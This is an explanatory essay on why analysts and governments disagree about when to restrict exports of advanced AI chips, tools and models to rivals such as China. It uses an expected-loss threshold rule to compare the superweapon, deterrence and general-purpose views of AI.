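# Why analysts and governments disagree about when to restrict the spread of advanced AI

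## What a threshold between withholding and spreading AI is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Over the same period American companies have sold AI to much of the rest of the world, often with the US government's encouragement. Selling a chip abroad brings the seller money and influence, but it also strengthens the buyer's laboratories and armed forces, and the buyer may pass the chip on to someone else. Many analysts think that at some point advanced AI becomes dangerous enough in a rival's hands that a government should stop the sales. They disagree widely about where that point is, and others doubt that it exists.

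### Denial and diffusion

Denial means keeping advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models from a rival, while diffusion means spreading AI widely through sales abroad and adoption at home. A government can pursue both at once towards different countries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the choice between withholding and releasing AI, describes how the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported exporting complete AI systems to allies and also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. The hard cases are the rival itself, mostly China for the United States, and the countries through which a rival might get the technology.

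Denial works mainly through hardware. Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and compute, the computing power they use to train and run it. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can share it and still keep it. Compute is physical, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control it more easily. First, training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Second, sellers can refuse to hand over chips. Third, officials can count chips and measure their speed. Fourth, a few companies dominate the key steps of the supply chain, including lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon.

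The Dutch company ASML makes the newest kind of lithography machine, EUV (extreme ultraviolet). An older kind, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), can also make advanced chips, though less easily. Refusing a country these machines is more restrictive than refusing it chips, because the country then struggles to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on large quantities of hardware would miss some specialised models, including military ones, because they need little compute.

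The value of withholding AI from other states depends on what kind of technology it is. On the superweapon view, the first state to hold sufficiently advanced AI could gain a decisive and lasting advantage, so even a short lead matters enormously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2024 memo that such breakthroughs could come within a few years. A study of the American debate by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, treats the memo as the clearest statement of the superweapon view.

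On the general-purpose view, AI resembles electricity or computing, and states gain power by adopting it broadly over many years. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, quoted in the Carnegie study, describe the effects of such technologies on the balance of power as "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". A state that invented AI first but adopted it slowly would therefore gain little from having kept it from others.

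### Indicator, value and action

A threshold is the value of some indicator, or the probability of some outcome, at which a government should change its AI strategy. A usable threshold needs an indicator that officials can observe or estimate, a specific value of that indicator, and an action to take once the indicator reaches that value. A warning that AI is "becoming dangerous" includes no specific value or action, so officials can agree with it for years without doing anything.

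Many limits in export rules do have all three parts. A current example is the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports. Its two indicators are a chip's total processing performance, a score that combines the speed of its calculations with the length of the numbers it handles, and the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. If the score is below 21,000 and the memory rate is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials review each application to export the chip to China case by case, provided that the exporter meets certain conditions. For faster chips, they apply a presumption of denial, meaning they normally refuse. Nvidia's H200 chip falls below both figures. For chipmaking equipment, the indicator can be the type of machine.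 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, for example, that American controls extend to ASML's EUV systems.

These are technical control limits for sorting goods. Officials can move them without changing their minds about AI. Before January 2026, the H200 chip faced a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, although the chip had not become any weaker. The legal publisher JD Supra sets out this sequence.

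A strategic threshold is the point at which the whole strategy should change, for example from selling AI freely to holding it back. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes the closest current example, a letter that required a licence to provide Mythos and Fable, two lines of model from the American company Anthropic, to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Because the requirement covered all foreigners, including allies, it amounted to denial by default. But it applied to named models, so outsiders have to guess which indicator was behind it (perhaps skill at hacking) and what value those models had reached.

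### The simplest decision rule

Suppose that a government must either withhold advanced AI from a rival or spread it, and that AI either gives its first holder a decisive advantage or does not. Let p be the probability that it does, L the loss from having spread AI if it does, and K the loss from having withheld AI if it does not. Suppose also that a government loses nothing if it chooses correctly. K would include forgone sales, offended allies and a weaker industry at home.

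| | Decisive advantage (probability p) | No decisive advantage (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread AI | L | 0 |
| Withhold AI | 0 | K |

Spreading AI has an expected loss of pL, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)K. Withholding is therefore better when

pL > (1 − p)K.

Adding pK to both sides gives p(K + L) > K, and dividing by K + L gives

p > K / (K + L).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if L is 99 times K, it is 1%. If someone treats losing the lead as an unlimited catastrophe, the threshold shrinks towards zero and almost any p will justify denial, which is a good reason to ask for a defence of L as well as p.

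In an invented example, a large power puts K at 1 and L at 9, so its threshold is 1/10, or 10%. An ally also puts L at 9, but it puts K at 3 because one of its biggest companies sells the goods. Its threshold is 3/12, or 25%. Both governments read the same intelligence and settle on a p of 15%. For the large power, spreading has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and withholding one of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so it withholds. For the ally, spreading has the same expected loss, but withholding has one of 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, so it sells. Neither government has made a mistake, and better evidence about AI would lead them to the same decision only if it pushed p below 10% or above 25%.

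### Four kinds of disagreement

Disputes about AI exports usually arrive with several quarrels mixed together, and the rule helps to separate them.

People may disagree over p, and much of that disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance and spread. The Carnegie study found that advocates of tight control often expect abrupt breakthroughs soon, while advocates of diffusion sometimes expect AI to take decades to spread through economies and armies.

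They may also disagree over the costs, K and L, as the two invented governments do. The dispute over a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies seems at least partly to be about these costs. Germany, France and three other states have backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), and Germany is home to two of ASML's main suppliers. The Dutch government also objects on grounds of sovereignty, a different kind of cost that is harder to quantify.

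People also disagree, less obviously, about which indicators bear on p. A demonstration that an AI system can do the work of AI researchers would matter greatly to someone who holds the superweapon view. Someone who holds the general-purpose view might hardly react to it, and would rather know how many firms and ministries use AI well or how large the pool of trained people is. These two people could accept all the same facts about the past year and still be no closer to agreement.

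The rule so far assumes that withholding AI prevents all of the loss L, but it may prevent only part of it or none. If e is the share of L that withholding prevents, the threshold becomes K / (K + eL). With e at one third, the large power's threshold rises from 10% to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, the same as the ally's, so the large power would also sell at a p of 15%. If e is zero, the threshold is 100%, which no probability can exceed. A person can therefore think AI extremely dangerous and still deny that any threshold exists. A government that keeps selling may have a low p, a high K or a low e, so its conduct alone is poor evidence of what it believes.

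The evidence on e is mixed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chip controls depend on abilities they do not give officials: checking who uses a chip after its sale, catching diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the controls appear to have made China invest harder in its own chip industry, and that they will stop working as intended once that industry reaches the leading edge. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* says that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty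 of AI development in China, even as Chinese developers adapted with more efficient software. This suggests that e is between zero and one, and probably falling as Chinese chipmakers improve.

American law already requires officials to consider factors that bear on K and e. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, they must consider how far foreign countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. None of these factors is an estimate of p, the quantity on which the superweapon and general-purpose views differ most.

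### What the rule leaves out

Governments seldom face an all-or-nothing choice. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips first. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved exports of 879,000 AI chips to China out of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to congressional records that Reuters described in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The simple rule cannot explain this result, because if every chip had the same expected harm and benefit, the best number to approve would be all or none. Approving about a quarter makes sense only if later chips do more harm than earlier ones, if the buyers differ, or if the figure is a compromise between officials who disagree.

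The rule also assumes that a government decides only once, when in practice it can wait and learn more. This favours caution, because a refused sale can go ahead a year later but nobody can recall a chip after delivery. However, the customer may have found another supplier by then, and the seller would have lost a market in exchange for a year's delay.

Other states react, too. Chinese officials have limited imports of the H200. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries required Beijing's permission, and that most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter, as Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China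 Despite US Approval* (2026). How much American hardware reaches China therefore depends partly on Chinese decisions, which the rule does not account for.

### The American debate in December 2024 and since

The December 2024 Carnegie study is still a useful guide to approaches to American AI exports. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers in the United States and abroad, and it distinguishes three strategies. One is control, which would confine the most advanced AI to a small group of close allies. Its supporters were mainly national security officials and analysts who expected dramatic advances soon. Another is diffusion, which would get American technology into foreign markets quickly, before Chinese suppliers could establish themselves there. It appealed to businesses and to analysts who expected such advances to take longer.

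A strategy of leverage would mean trading access for concessions. Some of its supporters wanted only promises about AI, such as promises to store a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) securely. Others would have asked a country to distance itself from the Chinese company Huawei or to accept American military bases.

The study calls these groupings crude, and people do cross them. Someone can favour controls on chips and oppose controls on software. Supporters of control tend to assign a high value to p or L in the rule, while supporters of diffusion tend to assign a low value to p or e, or a high value to K. Leverage does not fit the rule, because its supporters reject the choice between withholding and spreading AI and ask instead what to demand in exchange for access.

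In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework's new requirements, but an older rule that requires a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China stayed in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

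The 2024 map dealt mostly with countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, at a time when Washington was concentrating on holding China back. The bigger change is that since January 2026 the United States has licensed sales of fairly advanced chips directly to China, while closing indirect routes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

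## The case for restricting AI exports early

Supporters of early restriction rarely set out their whole argument in one place, and they disagree among themselves about parts of it. At its strongest it runs like this:

1. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI may gain a decisive advantage over the rest.
2. Compute is the input to AI that a government can most easily withhold.
3. China, the rival that matters most, is short of compute.
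4. A state that loses the lead will not be able to regain it in time.
5. The United States should therefore restrict exports before anyone has proved that AI is this dangerous.

Most of the public debate is about chips, because there are figures on them to argue over. The case for early restrictions depends more on the claims about decisive advantage and lost leads, which have much less evidence behind them.

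### Military leads and the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's 2024 memo, *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would give a state a decisive advantage. The state could use billions of automated scientists and engineers to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would also run the factories, so the state could build the new weapons in enormous numbers.

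Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead would matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, its troops had plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched them in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights.

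If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years at the old pace. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very suddenly. He thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

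If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a three-year lead would be worth six years, and few people would expect that to produce a victory as lopsided as the Gulf War. Armies must also build, test and learn to use what scientists invent. Aschenbrenner concedes that this could slow things down, but replies that the coalition's technology in 1991 was not godlike either and was still decisive.

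He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that it can control its own systems, but with a lead of only two months it would probably keep racing. In the memo, he therefore comes close to setting a numerical threshold, arguing that democracies should have a lead of about two years before superintelligence arrives and should protect that lead now.

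The memo's forecasts have a mixed record. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, grades three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. One of the open predictions is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, will arrive by 2027. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028.

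The prediction that freely downloadable models would fade was clearly wrong. The scorecard's author estimates that the best Chinese downloadable models are only three to six months behind the frontier. That gap weakens the argument about China, because anyone who thinks safety requires a two-year lead has to accept that the United States does not have one.

### Deterrence instead of a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper accepts that superintelligence would be decisive but rejects what it calls the monopoly strategy, in which one country tries to build it first and then dominate. It argues that rivals will also see what is at stake and will sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or, at worst, by bombing data centres.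 The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Aschenbrenner sees the same temptation to strike first, but he takes it as a reason to get clearly ahead and to offer China a deal once its leaders know they have lost.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, mainly to stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and rogue states, which might use AI for hacking or virology. They see China as a power to deter. Their plan therefore has separate thresholds for chip security, which should begin before rogue actors can obtain dangerous systems, and for sabotage, which a state would carry out when a rival tries to gain dominance.

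Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see roughly what the other is building, which may be difficult. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas suggests that China could hide large data centres inside industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, and that the United States might discover major advances one or two years late.

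### Withholding compute

Harithas's main argument is that export controls are about AI, not semiconductors. On this view, analysts who treat each new Chinese chip as proof that the controls have failed are measuring the wrong thing. They should look at whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough compute to match the best American ones. According to Harithas, strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will found a "hundred-year dynasty".

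He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But he thought China could still build a single cluster as large as the biggest American one at the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could probably keep up as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He expected the controls to have their main effect later, because if training one leading model takes millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestically made chips will no longer be enough.

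Other supporters think the chip shortage already hurts China. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls compute China's "binding constraint" and notes that Chinese technology founders say they are held back by a lack of chips rather than of money or engineers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

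The companies that dominate the supply chain are mostly in the United States and allied countries. According to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, three American firms account for more than 75% of advanced chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 80% to 90% of the most advanced chips.

Aschenbrenner praised the controls but did not think that a shortage of chips would hold China back for long. He argued that China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and that a determined state could afford the difference. He expected electricity to be the scarce input, and China builds power stations much faster than the United States does. He thought America most needed to protect its laboratories' algorithms and model weights, which spies could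 steal. He left open how many chips China could produce, and the figures since then support Feith on that point.

Restricted chips also reach China, apparently on a much larger scale than FDD assumed. In September 2025 FDD wrote that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, which are little use for training large models. But Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

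Some of the routes were barely hidden. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Its suppliers didn't need a licence because, on paper, Megaspeed was not Chinese.

FDD and Feith both reply that smuggling shows the controls are working, since nobody would pay a large markup for chips they could do without. The markup is good evidence that China is short of chips but poor evidence that a government can withhold them, and if a third of the country's compute came in illegally, the controls have a very large gap. The more practical reply is to tighten the controls. The November 2026 rule stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are barred from buying, and McGuire expects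 Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of ASML's immersion DUV machines to China.

Tighter controls would not satisfy every critic. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, and Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) argues that they cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. For example, a Chinese laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers to many thousands of questions, a technique called distillation. FDD replies that the controls were only meant to slow China down. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the case for them depend on whether a delay is worth much.

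Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) repeats the familiar objection that controls spur China's own chip industry. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a second paper from Harithas's institute, CSIS, argues that China's response to the 2019 controls on Huawei already shows that export controls will not stop Chinese innovation in the longer term. Huawei's founder has spoken of making China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says readers should take that aim seriously.

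Supporters answer that Beijing decided to build its own chip industry long before the controls, setting up its national chip fund in 2014. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without facing comparable American restrictions. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* adds that Chinese leaders know Washington could cut them off at any time, so a pause in the controls would not change their plans. This argument is convincing about the Chinese government but less convincing about Chinese companies, many of which would probably buy Nvidia's chips if they could and buy from Huawei when they cannot.

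### Losing the lead for good

The value of a delay depends on what happens at the end of it. Aschenbrenner predicts that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models will help build the next one faster and the leading country will extend its lead, so a country that is months behind at that point could stay behind permanently.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman are more cautious in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They treat a permanent lead as an extreme case that governments should plan for but not assume.

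The record so far counts against the premise. Chinese laboratories have repeatedly caught up with American models within months, using distillation, published weights and their own engineering. One reply is that hardware is much harder to copy than software. Feith cites a forecast that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei could grow to 17 times by 2027. Another reply, implicit in Aschenbrenner's memo, is that the past is a bad guide because AI has not yet automated its own development. He may be right, but then no amount of fast copying today could count against the premise, since a supporter can always say that the important race has not begun.

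### Acting before proof

Few supporters claim to know that decisive AI is coming. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan called transformative AI within a couple of years a distinct possibility. He said he planned for it but did not believe it was inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. In terms of the decision rule, he thinks p is well below 100% but high enough to act on.

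The case for acting early is mostly about timing. Refusing to sell finished chips has an effect this year, but refusing to sell chipmaking machines mainly affects the chips that China will make several years from now. In an invented example, a control takes four years to work, and AI has a 5% chance each year of becoming decisive. If the government acts today, the control has a 0.95⁴, or roughly 81%, chance of working before AI becomes decisive. If the government waits for proof, the control starts to work four years after AI becomes decisive. By then, on Aschenbrenner's account, the contest is over, and e, the share of the loss that withholding prevents, is close to zero.

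This is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but it does not help anyone estimate p, because it would apply just as well to a technology with almost no chance of becoming decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) presses this point, arguing that the toughest controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, and that AI progress seemed to have stalled in February 2026. Without that justification, the controls mostly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market.

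The claim about a wall now looks wrong. By June Feith could point to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and on 2 December the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. These developments do not refute the conditional argument, though, and Sullivan and Feldman accept a version of it.

Early restrictions might also provoke the conflict they are supposed to prevent. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan, compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that he had seen no evidence that China had decided it must go to war over chips, and that people who make the comparison often also say the controls do not work. His reply is fair, but it does not remove the worry, because Hendrycks and colleagues think that controls can work and that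 a bid for dominance would still invite sabotage.

Labenz also observed that the stated purpose of the controls keeps changing. Supporters first wanted to deny China cutting-edge military uses of AI, then to stop it from building frontier models, and more recently to ensure that America could run perhaps ten times as many AI workers. Sullivan answered that the logic had stayed the same: a country should not give a serious competitor an input to military power, and China's technology companies are too close to its armed forces to separate civilian from military use. This principle is coherent, but it does not specify the level of AI at which controls should start or end.

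The other arguments are not much more specific, as the table shows.

| Source | Stated or implied trigger for action | Observed or expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence within a few years, with a lead of less than about two years | Expected |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's bid for dominance, or dangerous AI within reach of rogue actors | Mostly expected |
| Harithas | Training runs that need millions of chips, around 2030 | Expected |
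| Sullivan | A distinct possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years | Expected |
| FDD | China's effort to bring advanced AI into its armed forces | Observed, but with no level of AI attached |
| Feith | A hostile power's access to advanced compute, with Mythos as a warning | Partly observed |

Feith comes closest to citing something an AI system has already done. But even he uses his example, Mythos, mainly as a sign of what is coming, including similar shocks in biology. The chip controls he defends also predate that example by more than three years.

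American officials have treated finished models differently, in one case reacting to a product that already existed. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### What would change supporters' minds

Sullivan and Feldman come closest to an answer. They sort possible futures by three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. If the answer to all three is yes, they argue, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. If China developed its own viable supply of compute, chip controls would become "essentially useless". If progress levelled off, copying were easy and China were racing,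 controls would offer less benefit and might in extreme cases do harm.

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment, and officials to change policy as the odds change. But they don't specify what levels of these indicators should prompt a change. Two officials could read the same report on Huawei's output and disagree about whether China's supply had become viable.

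Feith and FDD say less about what would count as failure. Feith treats Huawei's weakness, Chinese complaints and large-scale smuggling all as signs of success, and it is hard to think of a likely event that he would count as failure. He puts Huawei's output at 1% or 2% of America's. If it rose to a quarter while the controls stayed in force, his claim that they keep China from catching up would be much harder to defend, but he names no such threshold. The AI Overwatch Act, which he supports, would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire. The end of that minimum period is the closest thing to a review point in the current proposals.

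## The case for restricting late or not at all

Most opponents of early restriction view AI as a general-purpose technology. Some would keep selling until the danger is much clearer, and others think no level of AI capability would justify restriction. They rely heavily on economic history, in which the countries that invented a technology have often gained less from it than those that used it most widely.

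### How the United States overtook Britain

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks scholars who study the rise of powers should ask which country was fastest to adopt general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they eventually change most of the economy. These scholars have usually looked instead at "leading sectors", the new industries of an age, and assumed that the country with the most innovation in them would come out ahead.

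Between 1870 and 1914 the United States took over economic leadership from Britain. Electricity and chemicals were among the leading sectors of the time, and Britain and Germany had the advantage in new chemical inventions. Ding told The Wire China that the United States was very far from the frontier of scientific research. Its main advantage was in making goods from interchangeable parts.

Craftsmen who built machines by hand filed each part until it fit the parts next to it. New machine tools could shape wood and metal so precisely that any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product. Workers with less training could then assemble goods from identical parts, and owners could repair a broken machine with a spare. The method suited guns, sewing machines and bicycles alike, so its benefits grew as more industries adopted it, whereas a new chemical dye mostly helped the people who made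 and used dye.

If AI is like machine tools, a rival that obtained a leading model and used it badly would gain little. But the same history can also support restriction. The United States rose although other countries were ahead of it in science, so selling AI to a country that is good at adopting technology may be a mistake. People who accept Ding's theory disagree about whether China is such a country. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that China lags well behind the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

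The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026), an opinion article on a national security website, says that China is probably ahead in spreading AI. It cites more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the world's industrial robot installations. Downloads are weak evidence, because people can download a model and never use it. The robot installations are better evidence that China adopts machinery quickly, though many of the robots have little to do with AI.

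### AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that it will transform economies over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the making of products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but products take longer wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from cautious use in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades to go through a similar cycle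 of trial and improvement.

Adoption is slow because organisations have to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have capable AI. They think it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone else unprepared when the limits fail. They prefer resilience, such as finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them.

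They also object to putting a number on p, the probability that AI gives its first holder a decisive advantage, or on any similar risk. They argue that there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so the estimates are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of most such estimates, but a government still has to sell the chips or refuse, and in doing either it acts as if p were above or below the threshold.

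The essay expressly leaves out military AI, which is an important gap for anyone who wants to use it against export controls. The follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, deals more directly with rivalry between states. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, and most of them work for private companies, so Kapoor and Narayanan think no country can keep the knowledge secret for long or turn an early lead into a lasting one.

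### What its authors have said since

One of the essay's examples is out of date. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. In a July 2026 conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told AI researchers that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in their own field. He still considered the framework correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

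In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal. They said their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and had never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. This concession is important because it also applies to a hostile state's hackers.

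The same essay rejects nonproliferation but is milder about chip controls, which it calls "a modest intervention." It says that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line, but objects that controls do little to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, because freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Opponents of early restrictions compare AI with encryption software, which the US government once put under export controls. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison works better for AI models than for chips, which nobody can copy over the internet.

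By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's abilities to keep improving rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a new research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes, and will test for signs of recursive self-improvement. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

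The gains of 2026 have not refuted the framework, which never required AI to improve slowly. When the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 won the framework new supporters, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that anyone persuaded by one product had probably misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, one impressive product cannot refute it. Quick and deep adoption across many industries would be much stronger evidence against it.

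### Competition over inputs

A person can regard AI as a general-purpose technology and still want to withhold it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026) is by Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can limit. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a hacking campaign, and an inspector would see no difference.

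Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States and China are competing over industrial inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Ding or Narayanan could agree with much of this. But Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should immediately deny China and its partners as many of these inputs as it can, including cloud access, software and skilled people. They see no need for a threshold, because they expect any addition to a rival's industrial base to increase its power.

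The general-purpose view therefore supports sales only if they help the seller more than the buyer, or if denial doesn't work.

On the second point, the paper cites estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and says that strict enforcement could achieve ten. (The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this figure.) If half-life has its usual meaning, an eighth of the original control would remain after thirty years with a ten-year half-life, and 1/64 with a five-year one. If AI takes as long to transform economies as electricity did, the controls will have mostly worn off before the main benefits arrive. Denial makes more sense if those benefits come within a decade.

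### No threshold

Arguments for late restriction often combine three claims: that no threshold exists, that one exists but is far off, and that denying others access is self-defeating. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one and reject the others.

The Cipher Brief article makes the boldest of these claims, that AI develops continuously, with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". *AGI is not a milestone* likewise argues that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans. A nuclear test shows everyone that the bomb works, but AGI has more than 20 definitions and might have no immediate effect. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin warns that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of the race could do far more harm than the threat itself.

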